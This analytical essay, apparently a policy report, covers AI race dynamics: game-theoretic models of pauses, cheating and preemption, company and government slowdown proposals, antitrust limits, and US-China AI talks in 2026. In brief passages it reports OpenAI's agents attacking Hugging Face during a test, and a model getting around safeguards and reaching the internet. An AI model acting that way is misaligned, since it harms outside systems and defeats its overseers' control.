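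Between these extremes, if a year of cheating has a chance *w* of winning permanently, restraint requires δ(1 − *w*) to be at least 0.71. With a weight δ of 0.9, *w* can be no higher than about 21 percent. The five claims behind a decisive strategic advantage gave a chance of about 17 percent if each was 70 percent likely, which is low enough for restraint to hold, and 33 percent if each was 80 percent likely, which is too high.

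*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models cheating that nobody can undo. Two countries pause, and one secretly starts again. If the other finds out in time, it restarts too, and they are back in an ordinary race. If not, the cheater gets away with it. With the payoffs above, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches 71 percent, the same number as before, but now a probability. With the payoffs Gan chose, the threshold is 32 percent.

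The time available to discover cheating also shrinks during a pause, because computing power keeps growing and a country that cheats later advances faster. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the beginning needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. A follower that starts cheating after one year needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries.

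That date depends on invented payoffs and on the assumption that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. In the same example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes the leader, but the leader resumes on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. If only finishing first is decisive, cheating does not give that follower a decisive advantage.

### Launching before the other does

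The most pessimistic of the recent models has no room for punishment. In Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two players each decide when to launch AGI, and the first launch ends the game. Waiting allows more safety research, so the chance *π* that the launch is safe rises over time. A safe launch gives the launcher a prize *V*. An unsafe one costs each player *D*, whoever caused it. Launching also costs *I*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

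launcher: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

other player: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected harm from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however terrible the catastrophe. Tan calls this the *cancellation effect*.

Suppose *V* and *D* are both 100 and *I* is 10.

| Chance that the launch is safe | Launcher's payoff | Other player's payoff |
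|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 | −10 |
| 75% | 40 | −25 |
| 50% | −10 | −50 |
| 10% | −90 | −90 |

If both planned to wait for a 90 percent chance of safety, each would want to launch a moment earlier and get almost 70 instead of −10. The same reasoning applies at 75 percent and at 50, and stops only at 10 percent, where going first is no better than going second. So one of them launches with a 90 percent chance of catastrophe, although both would have done better by waiting. A planner maximizing the sum of the two payoffs would wait until the chance of safety was at least 70 percent.

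Tan uses the term *suicide region* for the conditions under which players launch despite expecting a loss. In this example, the region runs from a 10 percent to a 55 percent chance of safety. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the region would extend to 92 percent, but players would launch no later.

The incentive to launch first is stronger if each player thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a player puts its own chance of a safe launch at 50 percent and its rival's at 40. By its own estimate, going first raises the chance of a safe launch by 10 percentage points, which is enough to justify the cost of launching even if the prize is worthless. Several AI companies have given an uncomfortably similar explanation for why they exist.

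Tan concludes that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race by itself, because it would change only the players' estimate of *D*. Sharing the prize would work better, because if each side got half regardless of who launched, neither would have a reason to hurry.

The cancellation assumes that a player that lets its rival go first faces the same danger as if it had launched at that moment itself. But a rival that nobody is chasing might take more time. Suppose the chance of safety is now 50 percent, and a rival left alone would wait until it reached 75 percent. Launching now is worth −10 and giving way is worth −25, so launching is still better. If *D* rises to 1,000, launching is worth −460 and giving way is worth −250, so giving way is better. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters again, and a larger one favours restraint.

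### Stopping for good

AI companies release a long series of models and can watch each other between releases. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote him in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why such companies find it hard to stop together.

In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Until both have stopped, both risk a disaster that ends all profits, and the risk per year rises with the level of technology.

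Suppose a firm's profits grow at 30 percent a year from its own progress and shrink at 20 percent a year from its rival's. If one firm stops, the other is better off continuing until the *hazard*, the yearly rate of disaster, reaches 30 percent, after which it would stop too. Each firm can work this out, so once the hazard reaches 30 percent, either can end the race without an agreement by stopping, knowing that the other will see it and follow.

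The race ends very late. If the hazard starts at 2 percent and grows at 40 percent a year, the firms stop after nearly seven years, by which time there is a 50 percent chance that disaster has already struck. Both would do better by stopping together after four years, when the hazard is 10 percent and the accumulated risk is 18 percent. They don't, because if one firm stopped then, its rival would carry on.

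Slow news can prevent them from stopping at all. Let *a* be the growth from a firm's own progress, *b* the loss from its rival's, *h* the hazard and *r* the rate at which the firm discounts future profits. When *h* is constant and above *a*, Fudenberg and Koh show that racing for ever can sustain itself if news of a stop arrives at a yearly rate below

*ra* ÷ (*h* − *a* + *b*).

With *r* at 15 percent and *h* at 40 percent, this rate is 0.15, which means an average delay of almost seven years. A delay this long is tolerable because, at that hazard, a third of all races would end in disaster within a year.

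Distrust does more harm. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may never be willing to stop. The table gives the minimum probability that a firm must assign to its rival being willing to stop. If the probability is below that minimum, both firms race until disaster strikes.

| Average delay before a stop becomes known | Chance needed |
|---|---|
| none | 17% |
| one month | 18% |
| one year | 29% |
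| two years | 42% |

Just above these figures, stopping is possible but far from certain, and it becomes more likely as trust grows. With a one-year delay and a 50 percent chance that the rival is willing to stop, two firms that are both willing race forever at most 17 percent of the time.

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always make firms more likely to stop. If each firm thinks there is a 44 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, and news of a stop takes three years on average to arrive, there is an equilibrium in which both stop at once. Cutting the delay to two and a half years removes that equilibrium, because proof now comes soon enough that each firm would rather keep going until it has it. At two years, stopping becomes possible again because a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon enough. A moderately fast inspection scheme could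 therefore be worse than a slow one, though only within a narrow range of trust between the firms.

### Slowing to the pace of safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same two economists let each firm choose any speed between a pause and a full race, and change it at any time. Safety research steadily raises a threshold, but more slowly than a firm can race. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits, and the risk may grow with the distance. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold, so it doesn't require any firm to stop for good.

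Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an *effective hazard*, the constant yearly hazard that would leave a race's value to the firms unchanged. Its size determines which of two simple patterns of behaviour can last.

- Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), firms starting level at the threshold can't sustain pacing, and racing is an equilibrium.
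- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*a*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*a*, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

When both firms race instead of pacing, each gains only (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) in extra growth, because its rival's progress cancels part of the benefit of its own. If the danger is smaller than that gain, both prefer the race. The upper limit applies to a leader whose rival races regardless. Slowing down would then reduce the leader's growth but not the rival's, so the danger must be greater to make slowing worthwhile.

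With the same profit figures as before (30 and 20 percent), the limits are as follows.

| Speed of safety research | Pacing can't last below a yearly hazard of | Constant racing can't last above |
|---|---|---|
| half of full speed | 5% | 15% |
| four-fifths of full speed | 2% | 6% |

Faster safety research reduces both the danger and what a firm gives up by pacing. But "low risk" in this model can be very high by ordinary standards. At a constant hazard of 4 percent a year, with safety research at half speed, the firms race even though the chance of disaster within ten years is about a third. They count only their own lost profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

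Whether firms slow down also depends on where they start. Suppose the hazard is 10 percent, the discount rate is 15 percent and safety research runs at half speed. Two evenly matched firms that have already passed the threshold will pause to let safety catch up if doing so takes less than about 3.2 years. If it takes longer, they keep racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and the danger would continue in the meantime. Firms that would have kept to an early slowdown may therefore not keep to a late one.

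Fudenberg and Koh then add hidden capabilities to their model. Each firm keeps its newest models secret for a fixed time before releasing them, so a cheater can build a lead before its rival notices. If the rival responds by racing forever, the longest secrecy period under which pacing can last depends on the hazard. The values below use the same figures as before.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Longest tolerable secrecy |
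|---|---|
| below 5% | none |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 10% | 5.8 years |
| 15% or more | any length |

This is another form of the detection delay in repeated play, except that a cheater keeps its lead after its rival responds. When the danger is great, the prospect of the race that would follow is enough to deter cheating. When the danger is moderate, pacing depends on firms knowing what their rivals have built but not released.

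These figures depend on the model's simplification that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. Real systems can do damage earlier, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. Secret racing is therefore more dangerous than in the model, both for the cheater and for everyone else.

### Where the models disagree

| | Tan | *Racing to Ruin* | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* |
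|---|---|---|---|
| What a player learns about its rival | that it has launched, too late to respond | that it has stopped, at once or after a random delay | how capable it is, at once or after a fixed delay |
| Whether waiting reduces the risk | yes, through safety research | only if both stop, which ends it | yes, as safety research catches up |
| Effect of a worse danger | none on the launch | firms stop earlier | pacing is easier to sustain |
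| Effect of a large lead | calms the leader while the rival is far from launching | may make the leader stop sooner, once its rival has stopped | never makes a racing leader pause |

The models differ most on whether fear slows a race. In Tan's model it doesn't, because nothing a player does makes its rival more careful. In the other two, a firm that holds back can change what its rival does next, so holding back can reduce the danger, and firms have more reason to do it when the danger is worse. So whether an incident like the attack on Hugging Face makes companies more cautious depends partly on whether they expect rivals to respond to their restraint.

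*Racing to Ruin* also describes a case in which more danger prolongs the race. If stopping freezes the hazard at its current level instead of ending it, the firms compare their profit growth with how much another year of progress would add to the hazard. With the earlier figures, if another year would add 8 points, they stop when the hazard is 5 percent but continue when it is already 20 percent, because they have less future left to protect. Safety research that kept reducing the hazard during a pause would weaken this effect.

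The disagreement about leads comes from different assumptions about what the trailing side does in the meantime. In Tan's model, the leader can relax if it has reliable evidence that its rival won't be able to launch for a long time. A rival that has stopped for good, as in *Racing to Ruin*, poses no threat either. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower keeps racing while the leader waits, and the two begin pacing together only when they are level. A larger lead delays the benefit of pacing together, so it can tip the leader towards racing. An American lead over China would thus encourage caution only if Chinese companies couldn't use the time to catch up. Tan also warns that a trailing player that sees its rival about to launch may rush out an unsafe system first.

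The two models by Fudenberg and Koh also differ over how early restraint can begin. With the same profit figures, firms that can only stop for good carry on until the hazard reaches 30 percent a year, while firms that can slow down and speed up again can sustain a slower pace from 5 percent. The comparison is rough because the two papers define the hazard differently. A firm that can speed up again can threaten to do so if its rival cheats, a threat it would lose by stopping for good. But in the middle range of danger, the ability to speed up again also prevents a firm from ending a race just by slowing down, because a rival that expects it to speed up has no reason to follow.

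AI companies can resume training whenever they choose, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* comes closest to modeling the slowdown Amodei proposed. Tan's model fits a final step that nobody could respond to, such as switching on a system that immediately dominates all others. Anyone who uses it to argue that restraint is hopeless has to show that such a step exists and that a rival is close enough to take it.

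## Whether one company or one country can slow down first

A company can stop training new models today without a treaty, a law or anyone's permission, but it can't make its competitors stop. Much of the dispute is over how they would respond.

### One company alone

Anthropic, a company that could stop alone, makes the fullest case against doing so in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 paper by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The paper mostly describes how much AI already speeds up AI research. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company added to its software. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a small training program. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program run four times as fast. Claude's May 2025 model made it run about three times as fast, and the April 2026 model about 52 times. People still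 choose which problems to work on, though Favaro and Clark see signs that models are improving at that too.

They think that slowing down would probably be good if it could work. But they write that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. A useful pause would need several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. The laboratories would also have to agree on what starts and ends the pause and who decides. If such a system existed, Anthropic "expects" that it would slow down or pause as long as other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is not a promise, and Anthropic would judge for itself whether the others had done enough.

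Anthropic had already moved away from acting alone. When it loosened its safety policy, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors continued, according to Fortune (2026). The new policy commits Anthropic to matching its rivals' safety efforts. If every company made the same commitment, they could all keep it even if their safety efforts were equally poor.

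If the leading company is one month ahead and stops for good, the second company reaches the same point a month later, so the pause directly delays the frontier by about a month. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. Favaro and Clark are therefore right that a lone pause achieves little by itself. The followers might slow down a bit more because they learn from the leader's products, but the case for a lone pause depends mainly on how other companies, governments and the public respond.

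In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes that a company announce it has stopped capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and invite other companies to join. If none do, it starts training again. Suppose the company loses three months of its lead if the offer fails, and the whole industry is delayed by a year if it succeeds. If the company values a month of industry delay as much as a month of its lead, the offer is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 3 ÷ (3 + 12), or 20 percent. However, a rival that expects the pause to end after three months may use that time to catch up. Irving also acknowledges that conditional pauses require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about one another, which they tend not to do.

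Some critics want safety-minded companies to stop even if their rivals don't. Scott Alexander, the blogger who argued that most technologies aren't races, calls this view SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and opposes it. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If there is no mutual pause, he wants careful companies to be in front so that they can stop just short of the danger and use their lead to make one system safe, a plan nobody can carry out if all the careful people have quit.

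Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that people should prepare for a mutual pause to fail. But he thinks resignations raise awareness, and that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. The programmer Vitalik Buterin objects more sharply in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026). He argues that Alexander's plan is effectively the same as an openly nationalist race, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys hurry to be first. Any racer can reason this way, and in Tan's model of launching first, players have even more reason to hurry when each thinks they are the more careful one.

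### Whether a careful leader makes the industry safer

Anthropic answers such critics with what Amodei calls a "race to the top". As Amodei (2026) describes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a careful company publishes its safety methods, and responsible practices attract good staff. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

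In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic runs two races at once and draws its rivals into both. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he thinks the industry gets too little in return. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company in second place can still raise others' standards, which weakens the case for being first.

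Whether the bargain is good depends on how much sooner dangerous AI arrives because of the extra competition. Suppose Anthropic's presence has brought it forward by six months. If safety research would have cut the risk by 10 percent a year, Anthropic's example has to make the industry about 5 percent safer to make up for the lost time. If research would have halved the risk every year, the required improvement is 29 percent.

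CA23 criticizes Anthropic's race-to-the-top strategy but accepts that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, and that some of them say it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Nobody has measured either effect. The strategy seems most likely to spread practices that are cheap and easy to see. A long delay costs revenue, and outsiders can't easily tell whether research has continued in private.

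### The companies together

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) puts the number of signers at 1,324. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. The statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they want the option of slowing down later, not a pause.

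Six weeks later, Amodei called for an actual slowdown in three steps.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

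In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Parekh (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed the plan within hours, while Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, disagreed.

A company can pause its releases while continuing to build more powerful AI systems in private, and a test before release would miss this. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, could examine how it trains those systems, check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. In the models of races over time, pacing is easier to sustain when firms learn quickly what their rivals have built. Embedded evaluators could help firms learn this sooner without giving one company's secrets to another, provided that they report violations to someone who can act.

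In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. His five principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

- **Risk assessment:** a company must assess the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally.
- **Testing and auditing:** a government agency or a licensed outside body tests models, and can block both releases and training inside the company.
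- **Embedded evaluators:** the law requires every frontier company to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement:** a company must wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing:** a model that reaches a set level of capability can't go further in training or use unless its safety and security have improved to match.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded with an essay later that day. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that they proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Their proposal limits how capable AI may become, while Amodei's speed limit restricts how quickly its capability grows. Both require a reliable measure of capability, and a company that scores its own models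 would have a reason to score them low.

### What a speed limit would buy

Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security work can continue.

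Häggström (2026) calls the experiment hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate us from losing control, in which case six 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days.

Even that estimate assumes that research stops during the wait, but the company's older models could continue it. If research would go *k* times as fast with the new model as with the older ones, a wait of *d* days delays progress by only *d* × (1 − 1/*k*) days.

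| Waiting period | Delay if the new model makes research 20% faster | Delay if it makes research twice as fast | Total over six generations at twice the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 7 days | 6 weeks |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days | 6 months |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days | 9 months |

So even the legal version might fall short of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Its main value would come later, if each model could build its successor in a few days. A 90-day wait would then allow only about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait would allow 26. The rule would slow development most when self-improvement was fastest and people had the least time to check what was happening.

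Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait until its competitors have to. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world must delay that outcome unconditionally. But if the company's lead is less than a month, waiting 60 days could put it behind while slowing the frontier as a whole very little. That is a good reason to want a law that binds all the companies. It does little to justify waiting only 14 days, because a company could announce a longer wait that ends if nobody follows, as in Irving's proposal.

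### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that agree to slow down together may break American law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as those between competitors to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever their purpose. They judge many others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A joint pause could look like a limit on output, and an essay in Lawfare describes such a pause as the sharpest form of the antitrust problem for safety work.

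Good intentions might not protect an AI company under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that the rule of reason does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. An AI company that said competition was making its products unsafe would be offering a similar defence.

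Six days after Amodei's September essay, chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit, arguing that the company heads' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will have to prove that an agreement existed, and several executives praising the same proposal in public is weak evidence of one. Still, the threat of a lawsuit can discourage even harmless cooperation. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) fears that it could deter companies from testing models together or sharing information about dangers.

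The government could remove much of the antitrust risk of a joint slowdown. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Another Lawfare essay suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission state in guidance that they will judge honest safety research under the rule of reason. Even without new guidance, each company can slow down on its own, and companies can jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private pact, but not a reason for any company to race.

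### What Washington has done

The US government has already held back American models without waiting for China. At the start of June 2026, Trump signed an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). It called for a voluntary arrangement to let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it imposed no licensing requirement.

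Within two weeks, the Commerce Department went much further. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns that it didn't define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. To comply, Anthropic suspended both models completely until 1 July. Officials then had OpenAI delay the full release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

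These actions show that one government can restrain its own companies within days. They are hard to reconcile with the claim that any slowdown gives China the lead, since the administration accepted a delay of several weeks for the country's best models. But officials restricted the use of finished models, and the companies could keep training new ones. The decision also did little to address the complaint about consent, because the public had no say in it.

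The administration returned to voluntary measures on 29 September with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it together with the heads or senior executives of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control.

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
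2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this work.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the accord mentions no penalties and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, so a company could replace an evaluator who found too many problems. The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Its most useful part may be the third layer, which gives outside auditors a role at companies that had not offered one, and which Congress could later make compulsory.

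### Spending a lead on caution

The most direct answer to the race argument from people who accept that a Chinese victory would be bad is that a country that is ahead can use part of its lead to be careful and still stay in front. In his second essay, Amodei writes that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, and that the leads between American companies are a few months. The lead over China is the one worth using, but no company can use it alone. If Anthropic slowed down by itself, OpenAI or Google would overtake it long before a Chinese company did. Using the national lead for safety would require a rule for all American companies.

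Suppose America is eight months ahead and wants to keep a two-month lead, so it can give up six months. The table shows how long those six months last if American companies stop completely or continue at half speed. The extra time is how much later they reach a given level of capability than they would at full speed.

| Chinese speed compared with normal American speed | Longest complete stop | Longest period at half speed | Extra time from half speed |
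|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 80% | 7.5 months | 20 months | 10 months |
| 60% | 10 months | 60 months | 30 months |

If Chinese companies match the normal American speed, slowing down and stopping completely both gain six months. If they are slower, slowing down gains more time than stopping, because the lead then shrinks only by the difference between the two countries' speeds. If Chinese companies moved at 60 percent of the normal American speed, America could run at half speed for five years before its lead fell to two months.

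Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten export controls on advanced chips, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts, and argues that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. So Amodei treats the controls and a slowdown as complementary.

The evidence on whether controls can do this is mixed. By Epoch AI's estimates, Alibaba nearly matched xAI with far less computing power, and the measured gap between the countries has not clearly widened, so recent experience is closest to the first row of the table. To the extent that Chinese companies progress by copying, an American slowdown would itself move China to a lower row, but open models and distillation make copying easier. In July, as Willison notes, 235 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter defending both, and OpenAI later joined them.

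Computing power could matter more if AI systems take over AI research. Anthropic expects it would then set the pace, because a company with more chips could run more automated researchers. In that case, chip controls would slow China most during the period Americans fear most, and would leave Chinese leaders less time to respond to an American breakthrough.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's earlier proposal for an alliance of democracies, separated from rivals by supply chains and export controls, as Cold War logic. The main objection to export controls is that a rival that sees its position getting worse may act while it still can. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect cut off its oil, most of which came from America. Japan's leaders expected their reserves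 to last about two years, and decided to go to war before the oil ran out. A shortage of chips is far less urgent than a shortage of fuel, and China can make its own chips, but officials in Beijing could come to fear a similar deadline.

Controls can also undermine trust. Chinese state media already saw the September proposal as containment, and a plan that combines an American slowdown with tighter limits on Chinese chips gives them some reason to think so. In a stag hunt, where each side should hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same, the loss of trust could outweigh the benefit of the extra months.

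Chip export controls provoke China whether or not America slows down. Washington has limited chip exports to China since 2022, so America already runs that risk. As long as the controls stay in place, using some of America's lead for safety adds no further threat to China, whereas using all of it to race does.

### Self-interest and publicity

Anthropic called for restraint while it was preparing to sell shares, and a warning that a product may be too powerful can also advertise it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the June paper came out days after the company had reportedly filed for a public offering at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Karpf adds that by September Anthropic was winning the commercial race and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion.

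The suspicion grew when Anthropic delayed its next model on 30 November. It had listed its shares 11 days earlier, after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The shares rose about 7 percent on the news, although Martin, the national-security specialist, had expected investors to punish a slowdown. One day's trading can't show why investors bought, but the rise is some evidence against the claim that markets force companies to race.

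If the aim was good publicity, the results have been mixed. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's offices and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

A more serious charge is that the rules would protect companies already ahead. A uniform pause would freeze the current ranking, so the leader could keep selling the best product. Large companies can also afford tests and auditors more easily than small ones. But Amodei's rules would exempt smaller companies until they neared the frontier, and his capability thresholds would stop the leader first, while its competitors caught up. An incumbent that only wanted to protect its position would have chosen a rule that restricted newcomers sooner, such as a licence for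 every developer.

A company's lobbying is better evidence of its motives than what its head writes. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was not clearly better than no bill. In November, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states can exceed, and that it should not weaken companies' liability for harm. If Anthropic's lobbyists now support bills on those terms, the charge of self-interest will be much weaker.

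Nate Soares, a critic of the AI companies, sets a higher standard in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He argues that anyone who builds a dangerous technology because they think they would do it more safely than others must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. He doesn't claim to know whether building it for that reason is moral. By his standard, the essays and the delay count in Anthropic's favour, and the leaked bill counts against it.

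### What had slowed by December 2026

| Who slowed down | What they held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| US government, June | Anthropic's two newest models, for almost three weeks | national security |
| US government and OpenAI, summer | the full release of GPT-5.6 | officials' concerns about what it could do |
| OpenAI, September | training of its most powerful models | a model got around safeguards and reached the internet |
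| Anthropic, November | *pretraining* of its next model, the first stage of training, for at least six weeks | better security and alignment |
| Anthropic, November | general release of new frontier models | filters against misuse have to improve first |

Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following. These steps refute the claim that competition makes any slowdown impossible, but they are limited. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the training delay covers only pretraining and lets the rest of Anthropic's research continue. Amodei calls the voluntary measures experiments, so the company can drop them at any time.

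Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). That is true for a company whose closest rivals are at most a few months behind, but much less true for the frontier as a whole. According to Favaro and Clark, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months. If every company had stopped for six weeks, the longest tasks the best models could complete would afterwards have been about a fifth shorter than without the pause. Only one company delayed its training in November, so the effect on the frontier is probably smaller still. Gaining even one of the extra years that Amodei asked for in September would take nearly nine industry-wide delays of this length.

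## Whether rival states could agree and check each other

Unless chip controls slow China a great deal, America can't gain a year or two for safety by itself without using up its lead. It would need China to hold back too. Premise 7 says that this is hopeless, because the rivals can't agree on restraint or couldn't check that each was keeping to it. An agreement would need four things:

1. a view of the danger that both governments share, and that each believes the other holds
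2. a limit exact enough for both to tell when someone has crossed it
3. a way to check, without giving away military or commercial secrets
4. a response to cheating that leaves the cheater worse off

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials thought the talks would help Washington understand China's advances and weaknesses. In September the two sides discussed AI during trade negotiations, and China's commerce ministry called the discussion their first AI dialogue under that arrangement (Global Times, *China, US hold first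 dialogue on AI*, 2026).

During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments promised to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said both sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, and the Chinese one still uses the term AI. It also schedules the next exchange "in November", where the American text has "by November". These differences are trivial, but a treaty would have to define much harder terms.

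The incident channel could be useful even if nobody slows down. If American AI agents broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that two months after the summit, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Some people have compared it to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and nine years before they first agreed to limit their long-range missiles.

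US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans for the dialogue on 10 November. The United States and China would share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that they made no commitment to slow development.

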